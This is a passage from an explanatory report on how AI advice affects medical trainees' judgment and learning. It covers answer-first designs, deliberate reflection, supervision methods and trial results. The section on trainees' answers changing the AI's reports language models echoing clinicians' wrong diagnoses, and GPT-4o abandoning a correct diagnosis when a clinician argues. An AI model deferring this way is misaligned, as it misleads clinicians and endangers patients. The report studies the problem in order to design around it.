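Sánchez describes a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hospitals were already using the model when outside researchers tested it. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.63 at distinguishing patients who would develop sepsis from those who would not. Staff had not noticed the problem in routine use. A single wrong prediction looks much like bad luck, and it takes many cases with known outcomes to see that a tool has become unreliable. Trainees who had learned to expect one error in a hundred would find it hard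 to notice that the rate had risen to one in five.

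## Having trainees answer before they see the advice

Because standing warnings about chatbots' mistakes do little, some designers have changed when and how the advice appears so that users have to think about the case themselves. Researchers call this *cognitive forcing*.

| Design | What the trainee does | What the tool does | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer first | Records a diagnosis, then keeps or changes it | Hides its advice until there is an answer | The trainee enters anything to get past the screen, or clings to a first mistake |
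| Delay | Studies the case while waiting | Shows its advice after a fixed time | The trainee waits without thinking, and the seconds add up |
| On request | Decides whether and when to ask | Shows nothing until the trainee asks | The trainee asks at once, or is confidently wrong and never asks |
| Hints | Works out the answer from a clue | Gives a clue or part of the reasoning | The clue is too vague to help, or gives the answer away |
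| Critique | Writes a diagnosis with reasons, then responds to comments | Comments on the trainee's reasoning | The comments repeat the trainee's mistake or add a new one |

A resident reading a chest scan might have to mark any suspicious spots before the detector's boxes appear. If a box then appears around a nodule the resident did not mark, the resident can see what they missed and try to work out why.

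### The first test with AI advice

Doctors already had forms of cognitive forcing without AI, such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs, which are planned pauses to reconsider a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice. In an online study, they showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked which ingredient to remove to cut the most carbohydrate, and what to replace it with. A simulated AI gave correct advice for three-quarters of the meals.

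Participants worked without AI, with advice and an explanation shown from the start, or with one of three forcing designs. These designs made them answer before seeing the advice, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it while the screen displayed a message that the AI was processing the image. The table shows how often they chose the right ingredient to remove.

| Condition | All meals | Meals where the AI was wrong |
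|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Advice from the start | 56% | 8% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% |

Forcing reduced the share of wrong suggestions that people followed from 64% to 48%. But when the AI was wrong, people in the forcing conditions still did much worse than people who had no AI.

Overall accuracy was almost the same with forcing as without it. Since the AI was wrong for only a quarter of the meals, the averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy on the rest from about 72% to 67%. With forcing, people rejected more bad advice, but apparently more good advice too. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer a recorded answer to a 30-second wait. For a resident reading 60 scans a day, those waits would add up to half an hour.

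Buçinca and colleagues also report that the forcing designs slightly reduced satisfaction on average. Participants found them more complex than immediate advice (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They rated their wish to use the system often at 3.62 with forcing and 3.78 without, a difference that could be due to chance. People who liked and trusted a system more tended to do worse when it was wrong.

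The benefits varied with "need for cognition", psychologists' term for how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, people with a high need for cognition got both choices right 11% of the time with forcing and 2% without it. For people with a low need for cognition, the figures were 6% and 3%, a difference that could be due to chance. If only the first choice counts, both groups improved by around 20 percentage points, so the gap between them mostly disappears. Forcing may help people with a low need for cognition notice an obvious error but not solve a harder problem.

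It does not always work even that well. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper about manipulative chatbots, cites an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition.

### Holding on to a first answer

The clearest comparison of answering before and after seeing advice comes from a study of trainee teachers, *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026). Yan randomly assigned 240 students at a Chinese university to answer before seeing an AI recommendation, to answer after seeing it, or to work without AI. The students read classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. Yan drafted the recommendations with GPT-4 and then edited them, and half contained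 a deliberate error.

When the recommendation was wrong, students who answered before seeing it got both the plan and the reason right 53.5% of the time, compared with 37.3% for those who saw it first. When the recommendation was right, the figures were 65.2% and 66.2%. Answering first therefore substantially reduced the harm from bad advice without clearly reducing the benefit of good advice, though the study was too small to rule out a modest reduction.

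Answering before they see the advice may make doctors less willing to change their answers. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's output with the X-ray, and eight saw it only after recording their own answers. Those eight changed just 70 of their 10,560 answers, and kept their original answer about 95% of the time when the AI disagreed.

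Answering first made the radiologists somewhat less likely to follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong. On findings where experts usually agree, they were right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for the group that saw its output from the start. When the AI was right, they scored 94% and the other group 96%. Since the AI was usually right, answering first brought no overall gain. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray, but there were so few radiologists, and their speeds varied so much, that a real difference could easily have gone undetected.

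These experts had a median of nine years' experience and some reason to trust their own reading. If a first-year resident kept 95% of disputed answers, most of the answers kept would be wrong.

Trainees sometimes change their answers after seeing the advice, and not always for the better. In *Augmenting the accuracy of trainee doctors in diagnosing skin lesions*, a study of real patients, trainees recorded a diagnosis and then saw the three that an algorithm rated most likely. Their accuracy rose from 46.5% to 58.3%, slightly above the algorithm's 53.5%. They changed their leading diagnosis in 41 of 144 cases, to a correct one in 29 and a wrong one in 12. The net gain was 17 cases, so all 12 wrong changes replaced a correct diagnosis.

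Those 12 cases would make good teaching material. A supervisor could ask what in the AI's list persuaded the trainee to drop a correct diagnosis. Without a record of the first answer, the supervisor would not know that the trainee had initially been right.

The record is only useful if the trainee was trying. In the veterinary study, every answer defaulted to "no", so a radiologist could leave most of them unchanged and still be counted as having answered. A busy resident who knows that advice is one click away has a similar temptation to answer without thinking. One could check for this by comparing residents' first answers with their results on a test without the tool. If the first answers are much worse, the residents probably weren't trying. Asking for a reason, or for the location of the abnormality, would make it harder to answer without thinking, but it would also slow down the residents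 who were already thinking.

### AI first or doctor first

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues) compared the two orders in 70 US physicians, 39 of them residents. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was a senior author. The physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each, they listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against them, chose a final diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps.

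The AI was GPT-4 with custom instructions. In the AI-first group, 27 physicians pasted in the case and saw the AI's analysis before writing their own. In the AI-second group, 43 physicians first answered using conventional resources, such as UpToDate or Google, and then pasted in both the case and their answers. The AI was supposed to analyse the case independently, then produce a table showing where it and the physician agreed or disagreed, with a short critique of each diagnosis. Physicians could discuss the case with it before giving a final answer.

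| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| Conventional resources only | 75% |
| AI second | 82% |
| AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The 75% is the AI-second group's own score before seeing the AI, so part of their later gain may have come from taking a second look at the case. The comparison between the two orders is fairer, although the researchers randomised whole sessions of up to five physicians, not individuals. The AI-first group scored 3.0 points higher (confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6).

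On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (confidence interval 1.1 to 16). This would be expected if the AI was more accurate than most of the physicians and those who saw its analysis first followed it more closely. After seeing the AI's analysis, the AI-second group scored higher on these decisions in 52 cases and lower in 12.

Physicians assigned to answer before consulting the AI took about a minute longer per case (688 seconds against 631), a difference that could be due to chance. Six of them sometimes did not follow the procedure, for example by pasting in the case without their own answers. Without these six, the difference was 92 seconds and statistically significant.

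The researchers did not plant errors in the AI's advice, so the trial can't show whether answering first protects physicians when the AI is badly wrong. They also never tested the physicians afterwards without AI, so it is unknown whether physicians learn more by answering before or after they see the advice.

### When the trainee's answer changes the AI's

Answering first is meant to give the trainee two independent opinions to compare, but in the AI-second group the opinions were often not independent. Although the system was instructed to analyse the case before considering the physician's answers, Everett and colleagues noticed that its analysis tended to resemble those answers.

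The researchers checked 29 cases from each group, matched by patient. When the AI had received a physician's answers, its list included all three of that physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases, compared with 3% when it had received only the case and its list was checked against the diagnoses of a physician in the other group. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. The researchers decided on this check after seeing the transcripts, and it covered only two of the six patients, but the gap for diagnoses is very large.

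This is a particular problem for trainees. Suppose a resident wrongly decides that a patient's chest pain comes from the heart and types that in. If the AI then puts heart disease first on its list, the resident will take this as confirmation, though the list may only reflect what the resident typed.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested this on a larger scale, using simulated conversations about 61 published hospital cases. They tried 21 versions and settings of eight language models. When the input contained a clinician's list of diagnoses that omitted the correct one, the models included the correct diagnosis less often, by 5.4 percentage points on average. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's hardly changed. The problem therefore depends heavily on the model, and a hospital would have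 to test the one it uses.

GPT-5 without extended reasoning included the correct diagnosis in 75.5% of runs when it saw only the case and in 65.1% after misleading input. Adding a statement that the clinician was unsure, or an instruction describing the user as an inexperienced clinician, eliminated this difference. Both descriptions would be accurate for many trainees.

Lopez and colleagues recommend getting an easily influenced model's analysis before giving it any human reasoning. Trainees could still attempt the case before seeing that analysis. The software could save the trainee's answer where the model has no access to it, run the model on the case alone, and then show the two side by side, so that the AI's opinion is independent of the trainee's attempt.

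An AI can critique a trainee's reasoning only after the trainee has given it. Everett and colleagues cite two programs from 1983 that commented on doctors' plans. With a language model, the trainee can also argue back, but the outcome may be a poor guide to who is right. In the simulations, GPT-4o gave up a correct diagnosis 97% of the time when the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one. GPT-5 with extended reasoning did so only about 6% to 7% of the time, but when it was wrong and the clinician argued for the right diagnosis, it changed its answer in only 26% to 28% of cases. A trainee who persuades GPT-4o, or fails to persuade GPT-5, should go back to the patient's findings before drawing any conclusion.

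### Help on request

By default, a chatbot helps only when somebody types a question, so the doctor can think first but doesn't have to.

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) examined how the size of the penalty for requesting help affects learning. They had 124 adults solve logic puzzles that involved putting six objects in the right order. Participants worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without access to help, then alone again. A solved puzzle earned one point, and each request for help revealed the correct position of one object and deducted either 0.1 or 0.18 points. The "AI" was a simulation that never made a mistake.

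People who could get help easily asked for it an average of 6.7 times, compared with 3.3 times for those for whom it was harder to get. In the final phase, the easy-help group placed as many objects correctly as the others but took longer, at 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 87 for the harder-help group and 92 for the group that never had help. The difference in time is the clearest result. The evidence for the difference in requests is weaker than the averages suggest, because it passed only a lenient statistical test. So did the finding that the easy-help group's overall speed improved less than that of the group without help.

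Participants who had asked for help also did worse afterwards than those who had not, placing 3.4 objects correctly per minute compared with 3.9. This comparison is weaker evidence of cause because participants chose whether to ask. About 40% of those with access to help never asked for it, and they may have been better at the puzzles or keener to solve them alone.

Once the researchers accounted for each person's starting ability, the number of requests no longer predicted how much people improved, but the share of time they spent working before asking only just did. This fits the idea that a resident who thinks for five minutes before consulting a chatbot learns more than one who consults it at once. But people also chose how long to work before asking, so the extra time may not have caused the improvement.

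A small penalty for requesting help, such as losing a mark, could be useful when students work through practice cases, but it would be a bad idea on a ward. A resident who is unsure of a drug dose should look it up, and any design that discourages this puts the patient at risk in order to teach the resident.

### Giving part of the reasoning

Hints are a middle option between withholding the advice and giving it in full. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested a similar option, partial explanations, in two experiments. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest route through a network, and in the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Everyone saw a suggested solution with a full explanation, a partial explanation or no explanation. People were less likely to follow wrong suggestions with a partial explanation than with none, but full explanations reduced that likelihood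 further.

The suggested answer was on the screen in every condition, so that result may not apply to true hints, which leave the answer out, as the question-asking chatbots do. The tasks were also easy to check, since anyone can add up the length of a route. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. A useful hint for a resident would therefore point to something quick to check, such as "compare the tops of the two lungs". A hint about the typical texture of early tumours wouldn't help a resident much if they can't yet recognise it.

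### Fewer errors now or more skill later

Yan's experiment and the meal experiment are good evidence that answering first can reduce the errors people make while using AI. There is much weaker evidence that it improves how well they later perform without AI.

In one discouraging result from Gajos and Mamykina's nutrition experiments, people who chose before seeing the AI's advice did not learn. But the researchers measured learning only immediately afterward, so they could have missed a delayed benefit.

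Yan did include a delayed test, in which students judged six new scenarios without AI two weeks later. Students who had answered before seeing the AI's recommendations got 47.2% right, compared with 40.8% for those who had seen the recommendations first and 45.2% for those who had never had AI. The 6-point gap between the first two groups could be due to chance (confidence interval −1.7 to 14.4). The recommendations also gave students little to learn from, because half were wrong and nobody told the students which.

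The content of the advice may matter more than its timing. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) had 628 people choose suitable exercises with or without AI advice. Ordinary explanations gave the reasons for the AI's choice, while contrastive explanations said why that choice was better than the one a person would probably have made. People who saw contrastive explanations improved their unaided decisions more than those who saw ordinary ones, at least in the short term.

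In another version, participants answered first and the explanation contrasted the AI's choice with their actual answer. They did not learn significantly more or less than people who saw the AI's choice contrasted with a predicted answer, and they felt less competent and less in control. If that holds for clinical trainees, a tool could teach them by addressing a common mistake, such as confusing a blood vessel with a nodule, without making them record an answer each time. But exercise advice is very different from diagnosis, and a prediction of what most people would say may not match what a particular resident would say.

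No clinical trial appears to have shown that answering before seeing AI advice improves trainees' later unaided skill. The closest is probably the orthodontic trial by Niu and colleagues, in which residents committed to a diagnosis before seeing the system's comments, but the groups also differed in other ways. Qazi and colleagues' trial of behavioural nudges, or prompts to be careful, is aimed at automation bias while doctors use a language model rather than at their unaided skill.

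To test learning, a trial could show half of the residents a detector's boxes from the start, and the other half only after they had marked the scan themselves. Several months later, both groups would read new scans with the software off. The researchers should also record reading times, in case residents who answer first have time for fewer scans.

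## Using tools to review one's own practice

Trainees can also use a tool after the patient has gone home. By then nobody is waiting for a decision, and the trainee may know how the case turned out. Teachers call this kind of review reflective practice. Mamede and Schmidt (2023), in *Deliberate reflection and clinical reasoning*, trace the idea to Donald Schön and the philosopher John Dewey. Dewey thought people learned when a puzzle made them examine the grounds for a belief. Schön argued that professionals solve routine problems mostly by intuition, but that when something doesn't fit, such as a test result that contradicts the first diagnosis, a reflective practitioner stops and looks for another explanation. Practitioners can also return to a finished case and work out what to do differently next time.

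Medical schools have adopted reflection faster than researchers have tested it. Mamede and Schmidt found that two-thirds of the articles on reflection in six leading medical education journals only describe or explore it. However, researchers have tested Mamede and Schmidt's own procedure, deliberate reflection, in experiments for about 15 years.

### The steps of deliberate reflection

The trainee works through a case on paper or on a screen:

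1. Read the case and write down a first diagnosis.
2. List the findings that support it.
3. List the findings that speak against it.
4. List the findings that should be there if it were right, but are missing.
5. Write down another diagnosis that could explain the case, and repeat steps 2 to 4 for it and for any further ones.
6. Rank the diagnoses and choose one.

Mamede and Schmidt illustrate this with a 48-year-old man who became breathless, with a cough and a tight chest, while climbing stairs. He had had two similar attacks during physical work that month, and each passed within hours. He had smoked 30 cigarettes a day for about 20 years. He was wheezing and his blood oxygen was low, but his chest X-ray was clear. A fourth-year student filled in a table, shortened here:

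| Diagnosis | For | Against | Expected but missing | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | Wheezing, attacks after exertion that pass | First attacks in middle age, no allergies | Slow breathing out | 1 |
| Clot in the lung | Breathlessness, tight chest | Clear X-ray, normal breathing rate | Coughing up blood, a recent period of immobility | 2 |
| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | Heavy smoking, middle age, wheezing | Symptoms come and go | Long-standing cough, sputum | 3 |

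Suppose the student now gives the case to a language-model assistant but leaves out the table, so that the table can't influence the answer. The assistant's list also includes poor blood flow to the heart. The student's table has no row for this, although the attacks came on with exertion, the heart tracing showed minor changes and the man's father had died of a heart attack at 60. The table also omits the father's death.

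The student should test the new suggestion in the same way. The attacks lasted hours, which is long for angina (chest pain from poor blood flow to the heart), and the X-ray showed no sign of heart failure. A blood test for damage to the heart muscle would help settle the question.

### What students learn by reflecting

Deliberate reflection seems to help doctors most with difficult cases. In *Effects of reflective practice on the accuracy of medical diagnoses*, Mamede, Schmidt and Penaforte (2008) asked 42 residents in Brazil to diagnose 16 written cases, some by pattern recognition and some by reflecting. Reflection improved accuracy on complex cases and made no difference on simple ones. In a later experiment that Mamede and Schmidt describe, reflection again helped residents with complex cases. It helped students with simple cases, but on complex ones they did worse when they reflected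 than when they went with their first impression, so the value of reflection depends on what the person already knows.

Those are gains on the case being diagnosed. *Reflection as a strategy to foster medical students' acquisition of diagnostic competence* (Mamede, van Gog and colleagues, 2012) measured learning in 46 fourth-year students, who practised on six cases in one of three ways. All of them then diagnosed new patients with the same diseases, immediately and again a week later.

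| How students practised | Correct straight away | Correct a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the first diagnosis that came to mind | 61% | 52% |
| Listed several possible diagnoses | 62% | 48% |
| Deliberate reflection | 48% | 66% |

If these students had been tested only on the day of practice, reflection would have appeared to harm their learning. The groups were small, but the delayed benefit appeared again with 110 students in *How can students' diagnostic competence benefit most from practice with clinical cases?* (Mamede, van Gog and colleagues, 2014). A week after practising, students who had reflected diagnosed 67% of new cases of the same diseases correctly, against 51% for those who had listed several diagnoses and 36% for those who had given only one. They also did better on similar diseases that they had not practised (44% against 33% and 32%).

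This is a fairly large learning effect, achieved without AI. Some of it may come from spending longer on each case. Mamede and Schmidt cite an experiment in which just going through a case a second time improved diagnoses as much as the full procedure did. They also acknowledge that most of the research comes from their own programme.

Other results are less encouraging. Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018), in *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, randomly assigned 186 students in Ireland to give a first impression of four cases, or to fill in a reflection table with either two or six alternative diagnoses. The first-impression group got the final diagnosis right in 47% of cases and the two reflection groups in 42% and 41%, differences that could be due to chance. Students in the reflection groups switched from a right diagnosis to a wrong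 one 40 times and from a wrong one to a right one 30 times.

The students who reflected had the right diagnosis on their lists in about 70% of cases, so a large part of their difficulty was choosing between diagnoses they had already thought of.

A study of almost 400 clinicians also found no benefit. Mamede and Schmidt object that these clinicians had to list three diagnoses before looking at the evidence, so they were unlikely to get a new one from it. That may be right, but a procedure that works only if its steps are done in one exact order would be hard to rely on in a busy hospital.

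It is also doubtful that trainees pick up reflection as a habit. In *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis*, Kuhn, Mamede and colleagues (2022) used worked examples to teach deliberate reflection to general practice residents in the Netherlands, then had them explain it on video to an imaginary colleague. One to three weeks later, 28 of these residents and 28 others who had only practised diagnosing thought aloud while diagnosing four new cases. Accuracy was 59% in the first group and 51% in the second, a difference that could be due to chance. Contrary evidence, missing findings and alternative diagnoses made up 31% of the ideas the first group voiced and 29% of the second group's. Of the 99 residents who came to the first session, 43 did not complete the second, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

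Together, the experiments suggest that students learn about the diseases they reflect on, but much less about how to reflect in general. If so, a tool would have to prompt them to reflect each time.

The research also gives some idea of what a tool should supply. Ibiapina, Mamede and colleagues (2014), in *Effects of free, cued and modelled reflection on medical students' diagnostic competence*, found that students learned more, with less effort, from a correct worked example than from reflecting without guidance. Giving them the diagnoses to consider and letting them work out the evidence themselves also worked better than no guidance. Software could easily provide either kind of help. Timing may matter too. In another experiment, students who had reflected on two cases of jaundice remembered 40% more of a text they read afterwards than students who had only listed possible diagnoses. An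 AI's explanation might likewise teach more if it came after the student's own attempt.

Schmidt and Mamede (2023), in *Improving diagnostic decision support through deliberate reflection*, propose building decision-support tools around deliberate reflection, so that doctors review the findings in light of their own first diagnosis. The proposal has not been tested in a trial.

### Comparing finished work with the tool's

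Radiology departments already produce much of what such a review needs, since they can store the detector's output alongside the resident's preliminary report and the final one. Each pattern of disagreement teaches the resident something different:

| Resident | AI | Final report | What to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Nodule | Nodule | Whether the resident overlooked the spot or saw it and dismissed it |
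| Nodule | Normal | Nodule | What kind of nodule the AI misses |
| Normal | Nodule | Normal | What the AI mistook for a nodule |
| Nodule | Nodule | Normal | Why the same shadow misled both |
| Normal | Normal | Nodule | What the senior radiologist noticed |

The comparison works only if the resident wrote the report before seeing the AI's marks. The final report can also be wrong, especially if the senior radiologist had the same marks on screen. A biopsy or a later scan is a better check, and may be the only way to discover a nodule that the resident, the AI and the senior radiologist all missed.

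Software can also summarise a resident's errors over several months, but the summary needs to compare the errors of each type with the number of cases of that type. A resident who missed nine fractures, six of them in the wrist, may seem to have a problem with wrists. But if two-thirds of all the fractures that came in were wrist fractures, the resident missed them no more often than other fractures. Such feedback can probably change practice, since the junior doctors at Whipps Cross who received monthly feedback admitted the smallest share of their patients.

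Language models can also comment on a trainee's written reasoning. In *Beyond Socratic Questioning*, medical students interviewed a simulated patient, filled in a deliberate reflection table and sent it to an AI tutor. One student, whose patient was breathless, had swollen legs and was passing little urine, ranked a kidney disease first and heart failure third. After several questions about whether the evidence fitted, the tutor asked whether a disease elsewhere in the body could explain more of it. The student replied, "Heart or liver?" The tutor praised this, asked about the heart, and then named acute heart failure.

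The student ended up with a better diagnosis but may have got there by following the tutor's hints. In a later version, the tutor also received the interview transcript and asked more precise questions, such as whether symptoms that had worsened over a single week fitted the student's first choice, stable chronic heart failure. The student then made acute heart failure the first choice. Such questioning is closer to what a good supervisor does with a student's notes, though a transcript can't show whether the student would notice the same mismatch alone next time.

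### The CARE trial

In *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills*, Louie, Converse and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when trainee therapists compare their own work with an AI's suggestions. They followed 25 doctoral students over five weeks of a graduate psychotherapy course. Earlier research had mostly taken place outside the classroom, including a 2023 study that found an assistance effect: volunteers had more empathic conversations with people seeking support online when AI helped them. In 2025 the team also ran a randomised study of more than 90 novice counsellors, comparing practice with simulated patients alone to practice followed by AI feedback.

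In the new trial, students used a system called CARE to hold spoken conversations with patients played by a version of GPT-4o. One patient, Denise, was in court-ordered therapy and doubted that it had done any good. Students started a session whenever they liked, and afterwards the software randomly assigned them to one of four review activities with equal probability. The activities differed in whether students saw AI feedback and whether they reflected on the whole session or on particular things they had said.

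The feedback came from Llama-2 13B, a small, now old language model that researchers had trained on experts' comments about counselling. It assessed a student's response for skills such as empathy and questioning, and suggested an alternative. Students who reflected on particular responses with this feedback described how the alternative differed from what they had said, considered whether the patient would have reacted differently, and wrote what they would say now. Without AI feedback, students described what they had intended and how it might have affected the patient, then decided whether to keep or change their words.

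A micro-randomised trial randomly assigns each person repeatedly instead of once at the start. Students were assigned a median of seven times each, so the researchers could learn more from a small class. The design measures what follows each activity, not the effect of a whole term with or without feedback. Students completed 171 practice sessions and rated 91 of them.

| Review activity | Rating out of 7 | Difference in rating (95% confidence interval) | Difference in amount written, log scale |
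|---|---|---|---|
| Whole session, no AI feedback | 4.61 | Reference | Reference |
| Whole session, AI feedback | 4.66 | +0.05 (−0.91 to 1.02) | +0.31 (−0.29 to 0.91) |
| Particular responses, no AI feedback | 4.06 | −0.55 (−2.18 to 1.08) | +0.96 (0.21 to 1.70) |
| Particular responses, AI feedback | 5.90 | +1.29 (0.29 to 2.29) | +1.68 (0.47 to 2.89) |

Students clearly preferred comparing particular responses with the AI's. But the rating measures only whether they found the session valuable and insightful, not whether they learned from it.

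The reference activity was also weak. Because of a software fault, students often did not see the whole-session questions. When they did see them, they completed them after only 1 of 48 sessions. The trial therefore mostly compared reflection on particular responses with hardly any written reflection. When the researchers included the sessions affected by the fault, the advantage was 1.00 points (0.32 to 1.67). Students completed even the response-level questions after only 16 of 88 sessions.

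With AI feedback, students revised 15 of the 17 responses they reflected on, combining their own words with the AI's in 10 and copying the AI's version exactly in 5. Without feedback, they revised 5 of 10. Louie and colleagues see the combined versions as a sign of critical thinking, which is a reasonable reading. Of the 10 students who commented on this activity, 6 said they liked being able to engage critically with the feedback instead of taking it as the gold standard.

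However, nobody judged whether the revised responses were better, so the high revision rate could also reflect deference. The wording of the questions may have contributed too, because students with AI feedback had to write out what they would say now, while the others could choose to keep their original response.

The closest thing to a measure of changed practice was students' performance in their next session, which other software scored on four skills. After comparing particular responses with the AI's, students asked fewer strong questions (a change of −0.129, confidence interval −0.25 to −0.01, against a reference figure of 0.362). Their empathy did not change significantly. The published figures for a third skill, reflecting the patient's words back, are identical to those for empathy, apparently by mistake. AI feedback with whole-session reflection led students to make slightly more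 suggestions that needed improvement.

Louie and colleagues think the students may have been trying approaches that the software did not score. The result could also be due to chance, because a dozen independent comparisons would produce at least one false positive nearly half the time. Either way, the activity that students rated most highly did not measurably improve what they did next.

The feedback may have been part of the problem, because the course dealt with difficult moments in therapy, such as a patient who wants to stop, but the model commented on basic listening skills. Of the 25 students, 17 complained that the feedback was unhelpful, and 17 wanted the system to track their progress. Some students in the pilot at first treated the AI's comments as authoritative, which is risky when those comments are less informed than their teachers' would be.

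### Reflective writing and who reads it

A chatbot can turn a one-line description of a case into a convincing reflective essay, complete with doubts and lessons learned. Turner's coach at Cincinnati is one response to this. Cottingham reported in July 2026 that Turner was still reviewing the results, so it is too early to say whether the coach changes how students think or practise.

Students may also get a chatbot to answer the coach's questions, particularly if the questions are dull. In the CARE trial, 8 of the 15 students who commented on the response-level questions without AI feedback called them repetitive and boring. It might help to ask the student for one specific change, such as taking a family history from every patient with chest pain, and then check the next ten notes for it. Checking the notes would also measure what the student does in practice, which an essay can't do.

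Trainees also need to know who will read what they write. A system that stores every first answer, error and moment of doubt could be useful to a trainee, but damaging if the hospital later used it to decide whom to promote. Trainees who expect that will probably write vaguer preliminary reports and more guarded reflections, leaving a record of little use for learning. Programmes could reduce the risk by keeping practice records separate from assessment and telling trainees in advance which data supervisors can see.

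### AI scribes and the student's note

An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, which saves doctors time. A student who writes the note has to decide which of the patient's remarks matter, put them in order and explain how they lead to a diagnosis. If the scribe has already done this, the student may only check the wording.

*Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe on Medical Student Objective Structured Clinical Examination Notes* (Talwalkar, 2026) reports a trial at Yale in May 2025. All 104 first-year students examined a simulated patient and wrote a note without the scribe. Each of 47 volunteers then revised their note using one that Abridge, a commercial scribe, had produced from the recording. Fourth-year students scored both versions on ten elements from 0 to 100, without knowing which was which.

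The revised notes were about as good as the originals. The one notable change was a fall in the average score for the "chief complaint" (the short statement of why the patient came), from 69 to 60 (p = 0.05). Fully acceptable statements fell from 21 to 16, and unacceptable ones rose from 3 to 7. This is probably because only 8 of the 47 AI notes included the symptom's duration in this statement, as the scoring required. Some students seem to have followed the AI in leaving it out, although more than half said the AI note omitted important details. Because ten elements were tested, the fall could also be due to chance.

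Nine of the 12 students with the lowest original scores improved, while eight of those in the top quarter got worse. Extreme scores tend to move toward the average on a second attempt, so this doesn't show that scribes help weaker students. The trial can't measure learning because it had no group that revised its notes without AI, and students did not later write a note about a new patient.

These students also did their own thinking before they saw the AI's version, a form of cognitive forcing, whereas a doctor with an AI scribe normally starts from its draft. Two-thirds of the volunteers thought the AI note would be helpful as a first draft, and about a fifth agreed that regular use might reduce their ability to learn to write a good note.

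## Supervising and assessing students and new staff who use AI

A supervisor can't tell from a trainee's note alone how much of the thinking was the trainee's. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) mentions a second-year resident whose AI-generated note was flawless but who struggled to explain the reasoning behind it. It also cites a survey in which 85.5% of trainee doctors already used AI for clinical decisions, writing or research, while 97.1% had received no formal teaching about it. Supervisors may not be much better prepared. The opinion article *Deskilling dilemma* (El Tarhouny and Farghaly, 2026) points out that trainees often know more about the technology than their teachers.

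### Questioning a trainee who has used AI

In *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use*, Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin (2025) propose DEFT-AI, a structured conversation. The letters stand for diagnosis, evidence, feedback, teaching and a recommendation for using AI. DEFT-AI extends an older teaching method, DEFT, and relies more on questions than on instruction.

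In an invented example, an 81-year-old woman comes to hospital after two days of confusion. She has no fever and no pain when passing urine, but a urine test shows white blood cells. An intern types her age, the confusion and the test result into a language-model assistant. The assistant lists a urinary infection first and suggests an antibiotic, and the intern presents this plan to the supervisor.

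The supervisor begins with the diagnosis, asking what the intern thinks is wrong, what they asked the AI and why. Ideally, trainees give their own reasoning before they see the AI's advice, which *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes as a requirement of DEFT-AI. This intern has already read the AI's answer, so the supervisor can only ask what they suspected beforehand, and the intern may not remember accurately. *The arc of uncertainty across clinicians' interactions with AI* suggests also asking what the trainee put in the prompt and what they might have left out. This intern left out a sleeping pill the patient's daughter had mentioned, because it was mild and sold without a prescription.

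The next step is to discuss the evidence for and against an infection. Medical Brief quotes one of the method's questions, "How do you think the AI got there?" The intern realises that the assistant had little evidence besides the urine test. Nothing else points to an infection, and the sleeping pill contains a sedating antihistamine, which can cause confusion in older people.

In the feedback, the supervisor praises the intern for talking to the daughter and suggests listing possible causes before opening the assistant next time. The supervisor explains that many older women have bacteria and white cells in their urine without an infection that needs treatment, so the test alone does not explain the patient's confusion. They stop the pill, look for other causes and watch her closely before deciding on antibiotics.

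Finally, the supervisor recommends how to use AI with the next confused patient. The intern could ask the AI which of the patient's medicines can cause confusion and check the answer in a drug reference, but should list the possible diagnoses without the AI. Abdulnour and colleagues call someone who divides the work this way a "centaur", and someone who works with the AI throughout the task a "cyborg".

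DEFT-AI is a conceptual framework that Abdulnour and colleagues developed by drawing on more than 70 earlier publications, according to Medical Brief. Its support therefore comes from related research, not from a trial of the method. The University of California, San Francisco's *Diagnosis, Evidence, Feedback and Teaching (DEFT) AI* already presents DEFT-AI to teachers as a way to prevent deskilling, but showing that it does so would require testing interns working alone.

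### When the trainee and the AI disagree

*When Clinical AI and Learner Reasoning Conflict* (Heslin, 2026) proposes a method for open disagreements called SEED (surface, explore, evaluate, decide). One of Heslin's hypothetical patients is a 52-year-old woman with sharp chest pain that a student can reproduce by pressing on her chest. Her heart tracing is normal and she has no worrying risk factors, so the student wants to send her home with a cardiology appointment. The hospital's AI tool rates her as intermediate risk and recommends admitting her for repeated troponin tests, which detect damage to the heart muscle.

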